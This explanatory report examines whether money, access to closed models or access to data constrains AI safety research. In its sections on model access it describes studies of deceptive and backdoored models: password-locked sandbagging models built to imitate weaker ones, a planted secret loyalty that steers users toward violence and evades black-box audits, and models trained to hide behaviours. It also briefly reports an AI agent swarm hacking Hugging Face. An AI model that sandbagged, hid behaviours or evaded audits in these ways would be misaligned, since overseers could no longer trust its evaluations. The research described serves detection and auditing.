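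The best evidence is what AISI did when the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million. At £450,000 per project, that growth raised the number of projects the fund could support from 33 to 60. If AISI did award the full £27 million, it found uses for 80% more money within seven months. That fits OpenAI's account of its donation and suggests that money was the binding constraint in that round.

AISI might still have lowered its standards to spend the extra money. It could settle this by publishing the range of reviewers' scores for funded and unfunded finalists. If the best of the 41 unfunded finalists scored about as well as the weakest of the 60 funded ones, more money would have bought more research of similar quality.

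### Coefficient's grant to Resolution

The strongest evidence against a general shortage of money is the recent growth of philanthropy. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of over 50%. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that by September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year. These totals include global health and farm animal welfare, so they overstate what is available for AI. Still, some AI grants are very large for the field. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, received $36 million in November 2025.

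FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient and several other funders. It planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). If it succeeds, a lack of money had probably kept it small.

In July 2026, Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is about 13 times what Coefficient spent on all technical alignment and oversight grants in 2024, by Transformer's count. It is also more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project, though Resolution may take several years to spend the money.

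Resolution is guaranteed $108 million of the grant, while the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The guaranteed money includes a small budget for funding other researchers and shared services that the field relies on. Coefficient is the only funder for now, but Resolution wants to raise more from a mix of sources once it has results.

A third of the grant depends on recruitment, which suggests that Coefficient expects people to become the constraint once Resolution has spent some of the money. The condition on compute is different because money can buy compute. Resolution plans to use AI models to help develop theories of alignment, and nobody knows yet how much computing this will take. Coefficient seems willing to pay for more if Resolution needs it.

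A cautious funder might impose such conditions on any month-old organisation, so they don't prove that researchers are scarce. Resolution's announcement also includes no condition about access to the internals of frontier models. Resolution plans to pay to use AI models and to run small and medium-sized experiments on its own hardware, with no large training runs. Money and people may be enough for this kind of work.

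Coefficient also moved quickly, confirming the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. AISI took almost seven months from the launch of the Alignment Project to its awards. It had to compare hundreds of unfamiliar applicants in an open competition, which is slower than assessing one team. Even so, a team that a large foundation already wants to support can now get a great deal of money before a public funder would have finished reviewing applications.

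So some researchers can be short of money while the field as a whole is not. Funding all 41 of AISI's unsuccessful finalists would have cost £18.5 million, less than a sixth of the Resolution grant. The money existed but went elsewhere, perhaps because Coefficient thought their work less promising or because it never looked at the proposals. More total funding would help these teams only if some of it went to funders willing to assess many small projects. Resolution's budget for passing on money might help, since its researchers could find small projects that Coefficient would not have time to assess.

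In September 2026 Coefficient Giving was also looking for people to start new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, a public call that advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A foundation short of money would be unlikely to advertise for more ways to spend it. Coefficient seems to have more money for ambitious projects than it has people to lead them.

### Forty billion dollars a year

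Much more philanthropic money may become available. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, annual giving would rise by roughly $40 billion. Berger repeated this figure to Smith in an interview published in September and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. The increase would still be modest relative to American philanthropy, since Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

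The $40 billion covers every cause. At a public discussion in July, Berger said the figure was uncertain because it depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies and on how fast the new donors spend. Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient helps to fund, published a record of the discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?* About half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions, and most of the rest belongs to individuals connected with Anthropic.

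Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who has written a book on philanthropy, said at the same event that the estimate could be far too high. Wealthy people have usually given away about 1% to 1.5% a year, even after public campaigns for them to give more. Many may also use donor-advised funds, accounts that bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger was less concerned, saying that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports averages of 15% to 20%, but pointed out that it publishes no figures for individual funds, so some donors could be leaving their money untouched for decades.

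Small changes in the spending rate have a large effect. The last column of this table assumes that 2% of the money goes to AI safety research, which is an invented figure.

| Share spent each year | Where the rate comes from | Yearly giving from $400 billion | AI safety at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $40 billion | $800 million |
| 5% | Usual payout requirement for US private foundations | $20 billion | $400 million |
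| 1% | Lower end of Reich's range for the wealthy | $4 billion | $80 million |

Reich's rate describes giving by wealthy people in general, so it may be too low for money that donors have already set aside for charity. Even in the bottom row, new AI safety money would come close to AISI's £66 million a year, and in the top row it would be about nine times as much.

Reich also said $40 billion might be too low, because many of the new donors expect AI to transform the world within 10 or 20 years and so have good reason to give their money away before then. AI safety could get an unusually large share, since many of these donors know it better than any other cause.

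Half of the condition in Berger's projection has since been met. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, Thomas Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A donor who had promised shares worth $10 million at the offer price would have had less than that to give in late November and about $14.5 million by early December.

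It is too early to know how much of this wealth will reach charities. Staff of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares, and then they must decide what to support. A nonprofit that hires now because it expects a surge in donations in 2027 takes a considerable risk.

### Does private money replace public money?

There is little sign so far that governments are spending less on AI safety because foundations are spending more. The British government announced its £120 million for AISI three months after the Resolution grant. In the United States, the sponsor of the CAISI bill wanted five times as much money as the bill would authorise. If anything, the two kinds of funder have worked together, as in the Alignment Project, where AISI organised the selection of projects and private donors paid for more of them.

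Private giving can also fail to increase total funding if it only replaces money the government has cut. Berger pointed out that $40 billion a year is roughly what the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025, so the new donors could spend all of it on restoring that aid. The same could happen on a smaller scale at American universities. If a foundation pays for a doctoral student whose NSF grant has disappeared, the foundation's spending on AI safety rises but the amount of research stays the same.

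Berger sees philanthropy as a way to build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that people who gain experience at a nonprofit could later work for a regulator. Redwood Research is his main example. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger said organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropic funding.

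Reich thinks private money can start such work but cannot sustain it for everyone indefinitely. In his view, philanthropists should pay for long-term experiments and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to take over the ones that succeed. Private funding for AI safety would then create a need for public funding later. If a nonprofit develops a good test for dangerous models, someone has to run it on every new model for years, and a foundation may move on to another cause in that time.

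### Money from the companies under study

AI companies and their shareholders are a growing source of funding for research that may find fault with those companies. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on what frontier companies are worth. Suppose a nonprofit discovers that a leading model is unsafe and the company's share price halves. Donors who hold the shares then have less to give, perhaps just when the discovery has made further research more urgent. A donor who understands this might prefer to fund research that is less likely to hurt the company, even if nobody there asks them to.

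A simpler problem with direct support is that the company can stop paying. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. The new British biosecurity laboratory will depend on companies even more. The support that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised could be worth twice the government's £100 million, and it consists of resources and services rather than cash (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). Credits tie the laboratory to the two companies' products in a way that cash would not, though the laboratory could presumably buy other models with its own funds.

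Funders reply that they can separate the source of the money from decisions about how to spend it. OpenAI wrote that its grant would not influence how the Alignment Project selects research, and a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. AISI and its reviewers judged the proposals, which is a real safeguard. But AISI's guidance also allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria, so OpenAI's assurance depends partly on its choosing not to do so.

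Berger rejects the view, held by some, that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025 and that more were joining all the time. Smith says Coefficient is also popular with Anthropic executives. If they become major donors, Coefficient will find it harder to stay independent of Anthropic's share price.

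FAR.AI instead takes money from many places. It says this helps keep its research independent, although one of its funders, the AI Safety Fund, is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A nonprofit with five equal funders can risk offending one of them, because it would lose only 20% of its income. Having several funders helps less if they all hold shares in AI companies, since a fall in the market would reduce all their giving at once. Resolution has a single funder, so for now it can't spread either risk, though $108 million in firm commitments should let it ignore a good deal of pressure.

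Public money doesn't depend on share prices, but it brings political pressure. Kovac reported on a proposed rule that would let political appointees instead of expert reviewers choose which research the US government funds. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American testing centre now report informally to the White House. A research group is probably safest with some public and some private funding, because a minister and a shareholder are unlikely to object to the same findings. Donors with AI shares could also sell some before they promise grants, so that researchers' income for the next three years doesn't depend on the company they are investigating.

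## The case that access to models is the constraint

A research group with secure funding may still need a company's permission to study its closed frontier models. People who consider access the main constraint argue that these models are the most worth studying, because they are the most capable and a flaw in one could affect a great many users. AISI's Alignment Project doesn't list access to models' internals among its benefits, so more grants of this kind wouldn't give more researchers that access.

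Even the specialists whom companies invite to test their models often get little access. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators could often only send prompts and read answers, knew little about how the company had built the model, and had days rather than weeks to work.

### What each level of access can answer

Charnock and colleagues separate three things a company can grant: use of the model, information about it, and time.

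The minimum access a company can offer outside researchers is the product it already sells. They can use it to test whether the chatbot will give a stranger instructions for making a poison. If it refuses, they can't tell whether the underlying model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards.

Fuller black-box access starts before release and lets testers turn the safeguards off. They may get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also be able to switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Some testers may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Testers can then estimate how much the model would help a novice make a pathogen if every safeguard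 failed. A low score may still understate what the model can do, because even thousands of prompts cover a tiny share of the possible inputs.

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box. Testers can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and they can fine-tune the model on data they choose. Probabilities make rare behaviour much easier to measure. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but can read its probability from a single run. Fine-tuning helps testers estimate how dangerous the model could become if a customer retrained it. They see only part of the model's internal activity, so they usually can't trace how it arrives at an answer.

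White-box access lets researchers read and alter all of a model's internal activity, train the model towards any objective they devise, and examine the classifiers directly. They can check, for example, whether a model's internal activity during a wrong answer resembles its activity when told to lie. They can't tell from the finished model which part of its training caused the behaviour. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

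Information about the training data, the set-up in which customers use the model, the company's own test results and the design of the safeguards can fill some of these gaps. A company can limit what it shares to a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full internal reports, an evaluator could check whether the company had published only scores measured with safeguards on, which make a model look less dangerous. But company documents can't cover questions that nobody at the company has investigated.

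Short testing periods limit what testers can do with the access they have. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests and find out whether a model crosses a known danger threshold, but rarely enough to design a test for an ability nobody has measured before or to repeat failed runs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations. During a longer period, however, the company may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one testers examined.

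Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three packages, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They think companies could already offer the middle package, which includes fine-tuning and word probabilities. They warn that one kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, they think a tester with the whole training dataset who can only send prompts would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

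### Testing whether a model hides an ability

Companies decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do. If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on these tests, testers could miss a dangerous ability and the company could release the model with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a contest to test how well different methods detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. It spent 160 person-hours using prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, then 80 more with permission to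 fine-tune them.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, with a habit of switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless, a weak model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

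The blue team probably exaggerated its percentages, because the rules rewarded confident answers. Still, before fine-tuning, the team was wrong about four of the five models, and it recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release.

Reading the models' answers is enough to catch clumsy sandbagging. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by spotting mistakes that looked intentional. Cedar was much harder to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate the answers of a weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar gave 8 instead of 11, and its working looked like an honest mistake. Trying different prompts didn't help either, because they improved Cedar's scores less than those of some harmless models.

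A helpful-only version would remove another false negative, in which a tester mistakes a refusal for inability. It would not have exposed the sandbaggers Cedar or Oak, whose scores did not rise when Taylor and colleagues trained them not to refuse.

The first good evidence against Cedar came from its internal activity. The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish a model's activity during honest statements from its activity during dishonest ones. Cedar's dishonesty scores were high across many tests. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives and were no use on Oak, so the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its mind.

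Fine-tuning convinced the team that Cedar was holding back. For each test, the team trained the model on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then measured how much its score improved. A model that lacks an ability should learn little from one example, but Cedar's scores jumped by amounts that roughly matched how much it had been holding back. The method isn't fully reliable, though. Baobab, a harmless model, also gained 10 percentage points on a science test, and the team continued to suspect it.

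The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time. Oak was sandbagging on only one task, which involved tools, and the team had not managed to train the models on tasks of that kind. The training it did carry out presumably made Oak look as if it was not sandbagging. After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking problem, and its score rose by 35 points. This is weaker evidence than the result for Cedar, because they already knew Oak was sandbagging, but a few more days might well have removed the last false negative.

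The blue team did not know how the red team had trained the models. A training record would probably have settled both cases at once, because it would have shown a strong model learning to copy a weak one.

The most useful step in the contest was fine-tuning on the tester's own data, which requires only the middle package of access. A company could allow it on its own servers without handing over any weights. However, the blue team had the weights of all five models and still classified only two correctly at the end. Access would be much less useful to a team without the skill and time to use it. The two sandbagging models also depended on passwords that the red team had planted. A model that hides its abilities for its own reasons might be easier to catch if it reasons openly about doing so, or harder if it adapts to resist training.

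### Experiments with more and less access

In 2024 Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. They relied partly on earlier experiments in which prompts failed to reveal backdoors. Researchers have since tested the claim more directly by planting a secret in a model and comparing how well different methods find it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight model, to secretly serve one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for instance through violence. They did this in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions and in almost no others. Five kinds of black-box audit never detected the behaviour when the testers did not know who the politician was, even if they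 knew the conditions that triggered it. Testers who knew the name succeeded in at most 17% of attempts, based on only 30 answers.

Lamerton and Roger also had an AI model read samples of the training data and rate how worrying each one was. It identified planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although with more false alarms than at higher concentrations. This result is more hopeful than Charnock and colleagues' view of backdoors, because a tester who can read the training data may be able to find a planted behaviour without triggering it.

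The best evidence against the need for deep access is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. With its best tool, a black-box method that used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, it found the behaviour 58% of the time. White-box tools helped on some models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group where they worked best, but one of them cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

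So for many hidden behaviours, cleverer prompting may be more useful than access to the model's internals. Testers may still need more than a chatbot subscription, because the three best tools required them to write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text outside the chat format, and many commercial services don't allow this. The agent also had no tool for fine-tuning, the method that caught Cedar. The white-box tools did poorly partly because the agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence.

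Together, the three experiments support a narrower claim than Casper, Kolt and colleagues made. Black-box access can be enough when a behaviour shows up fairly often and testers can prompt freely. It works badly when the behaviour is rare or when someone has trained the model to imitate genuine failure. In those cases, fine-tuning and training data help more than inspecting the model's internals, at least with the tools of 2025 and early 2026.

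### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these experiments used open-weight models in which researchers had planted the answer themselves. In autumn 2026, METR set out to discover how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is a better example of a question that outsiders could not have settled. If AI systems help build their successors much faster, governments and safety researchers will have less time to prepare for each new generation.

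According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use in each area of training, staff numbers, surveys on the use of AI, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, METR received a lot of information and time but limited use of the models.

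METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as the historical rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible.

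METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders trying to work out how much AI had raised productivity at Anthropic had one public figure to go on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from that figure that coding agents had at least doubled what Anthropic's researchers could get done, though some colleagues disagreed.

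If researchers' output doubled, the pace of progress would rise by much less, because progress also depends on computing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of new ideas grows with the square root of researchers' effective labour, so doubling the labour gives 1.4 times the rate of new ideas. Cotra's other figures imply that ideas account for between half and two-thirds of overall progress, so overall progress would speed up by only about 20% to 30%. Kwa's public estimate was a minimum, so it was compatible with either a modest acceleration or a very large one.

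Public benchmark scores were also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, points out that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

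Anthropic had published its own estimates, however, and they weren't far from METR's figure of 1.9. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the documentation for one model and about 1.7 for another. But outsiders had no way to check these estimates or to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk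 of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

In an earlier case, extra access changed METR's opinion of a company's argument but had little effect on its opinion of the risk. In May, METR (2026) used unpublished material to review Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and it judged the published evidence inadequate. Yet METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

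Even after METR's autumn assessment, other researchers can't check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, has not seen METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

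METR's access therefore produced a finding that others must take largely on trust. This is still considerably better than relying on the company alone, but it adds less to research than access usually does, because other groups can't reanalyse the data or look for mistakes.

### Objections to wider access

Some researchers doubt that a lack of access holds back much of the field. The theoretical projects that AISI funds can go ahead without access. The experiments on sandbagging and secret loyalties were possible because anyone can download Llama or Qwen. If most new methods come from work like this, a funder can support years of useful research without asking a company for access.

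Open-weight models are enough for inventing methods, but the case that they are enough for applying them is less convincing. A probe that detects dishonesty in Llama might miss it in a much more capable closed model, and nobody outside the company can find out without testing the probe on that model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that worked on their easier models often made the agent perform worse on harder ones. How far open-weight models can substitute for closed ones is a large, separate question, but METR could not have learned how fast Anthropic's models were improving from any experiment on Llama.

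Security is the most serious objection. Stolen weights cannot be recovered, and a thief could strip out the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how access short of the weights could also cause harm. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. With full access to internal activity and gradients (the signals that guide training), an attacker might reconstruct parts of the model, or conceivably all of it. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

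The main technical safeguard is structured access, in which testers send their experiments to the company's servers and get back results, so the weights never leave the company. The company can log every action, give each tester only the tools the project requires, and close accounts automatically when the project ends. For the most sensitive work, it can require testers to work at its offices. Other technology, such as secure enclaves, would let someone analyse a model without seeing it, but is still awkward at this scale because all the parties must be online at once. Contracts also bind testers to non-disclosure and give the company a right to review their publications. Inspectors in finance and medicine already work under many of these arrangements.

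These measures protect model weights better than they protect ideas. A tester who learns how a company trains its models can't forget it, and a non-disclosure agreement can only deter them from telling others. Besides harming the company commercially, leaked research could speed up every developer and leave less time for safety work. Redaction addresses this risk but withholds information from readers, as it did from METR's.

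Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but don't estimate the odds, which would depend heavily on how many teams a company admits. Suppose each team had a 1% chance of causing a serious leak in a given year. The total risk would be about 2% with two teams and 26% with thirty. If structured access cut the risk per team to 0.1%, the total with thirty teams would be only 3%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a company could reasonably trust a few evaluators with its internal records and still want much stronger technical controls before opening its models to dozens of university groups.

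Outsiders also take up employees' time. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its project, and Anthropic's staff had to sit for interviews, collect data and check the drafts for confidential material. A company that did this for thirty groups would need a department for it, and the people best able to help would often be its own safety researchers. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that each project doesn't begin with a negotiation, and one employee to coordinate visitors. Structured access should also help, because the company builds the system once and each further user then adds much less work. The company would still have to supervise each project that depends on interviews and internal documents individually.

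### What different kinds of research need

The access a project needs depends on whether it aims to develop a method or to establish something about a particular closed model. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the access levels that Charnock and colleagues describe and on the experiments above.

| Type of research | Least access for useful work | Least access for a finding about a closed frontier model |
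|---|---|---|
| Theory | None | None for a proof; usually black-box access to check a prediction |
| Interpretability | White-box access to an open-weight model | White-box access, which could be through tools on the company's servers |
| Capability testing | Black-box access to a model on sale | Black-box access before release with safeguards off, plus fine-tuning and several weeks if the model might be hiding an ability |
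| Audits of safeguards | Black-box access to a product on sale | Black-box access with the power to switch safeguards on and off, their scores for each prompt, and information about their design |
| Studies of training | Enough compute to train small models | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of the data and computing used |

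## The case that access to data is the constraint

A researcher who can prompt a model, or even inspect its weights, can study how it behaves in experiments. But the researcher needs records to find out how customers use the model, what it was trained on or how often its safeguards have failed, and often only the developer has them. People who see data as the main constraint argue that important safety questions go unanswered for lack of these records, even though the methods for answering them are often simple and cheap.

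### Four kinds of records

| Kind of data | A safety question that depends on it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the model pick up a dangerous skill or a planted behaviour from particular documents? | The developer, and firms that sell it data |
| Records of training runs | How fast are models improving, and is the cause better methods or more compute? | The developer |
| Logs of real use | Do chatbots make lonely people lonelier, and how often do people try to misuse them? | The developer, and businesses that build products on the model; users can save their own conversations |
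| Reports of incidents and failed safeguards | Which safeguards fail, how often, and with what harm? | The developer, its customers and the victims |

Outsiders can sometimes make their own substitute for training data, as Lamerton and Roger did when they planted examples in an open-weight model, but nobody can do the same for a company's incident records. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, links to a brief report that OpenAI published about a breach of its infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym. The report can help outsiders understand that breach. To estimate how common such breaches are, they would also need to know about any that OpenAI did not write up, and how many tests ran without trouble.

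### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a small set of training records, and outsiders put them to use within days.

Companies train language models in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 25% gives 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives 0. The loss is the average over all N tokens in the test text:

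loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on 22 November, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the release shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but argues that the industry's need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

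Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the slope changed in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year and began to grow by about 17% a year.

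Before OpenAI released its perplexity figures, outsiders had to judge progress mainly from public test scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Test scores measure the finished model, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Using OpenAI's figures, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so both stages may now be contributing.

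gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its model of about March 2026 combined the results of two years of research. On this view, the backlog explains the steep line without any speed-up from AI. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI's figures make it easier to test. If gw is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, which anyone will be able to check if the company keeps publishing its figures.

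The figures also have technical weaknesses. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and may not have corrected for the change.

Outsiders can run experiments on pretraining, but only on a tiny scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that regulators have used as a threshold for the largest models. The results might not hold for frontier models, because some improvements give large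 gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Davidson wants companies to publish their own measurements of algorithmic progress, which would help show whether AI could drive runaway progress through better software alone.

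On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described as a response in kind to OpenAI's release. Each company tests on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Kaplan also warned against reading too much into loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. A researcher with only the loss figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. To avoid such mistakes, outsiders also need records of the later training.

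On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that a rule based only on this threshold could miss some highly capable models. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Even so, people had been designing rules around a quantity they could only guess.

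Outsiders also have to trust companies not to manipulate the numbers they publish. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider an agreed limit on how low a model's loss can go. A company could evade it by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, because the model's measured loss would be infinite. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would need to read the training code and datasets to catch subtler ones.

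Still, this was an efficient way to enable research. A place in an access programme serves one team and takes up a company's staff time, while any number of people can use a published record. Within ten days, METR, Mowshowitz, and Larsen and colleagues had all published analyses of OpenAI's 13 models, using little more than a spreadsheet. For this question, access to data was the constraint, and a larger grant would not have helped.

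### What people have learned from records of use

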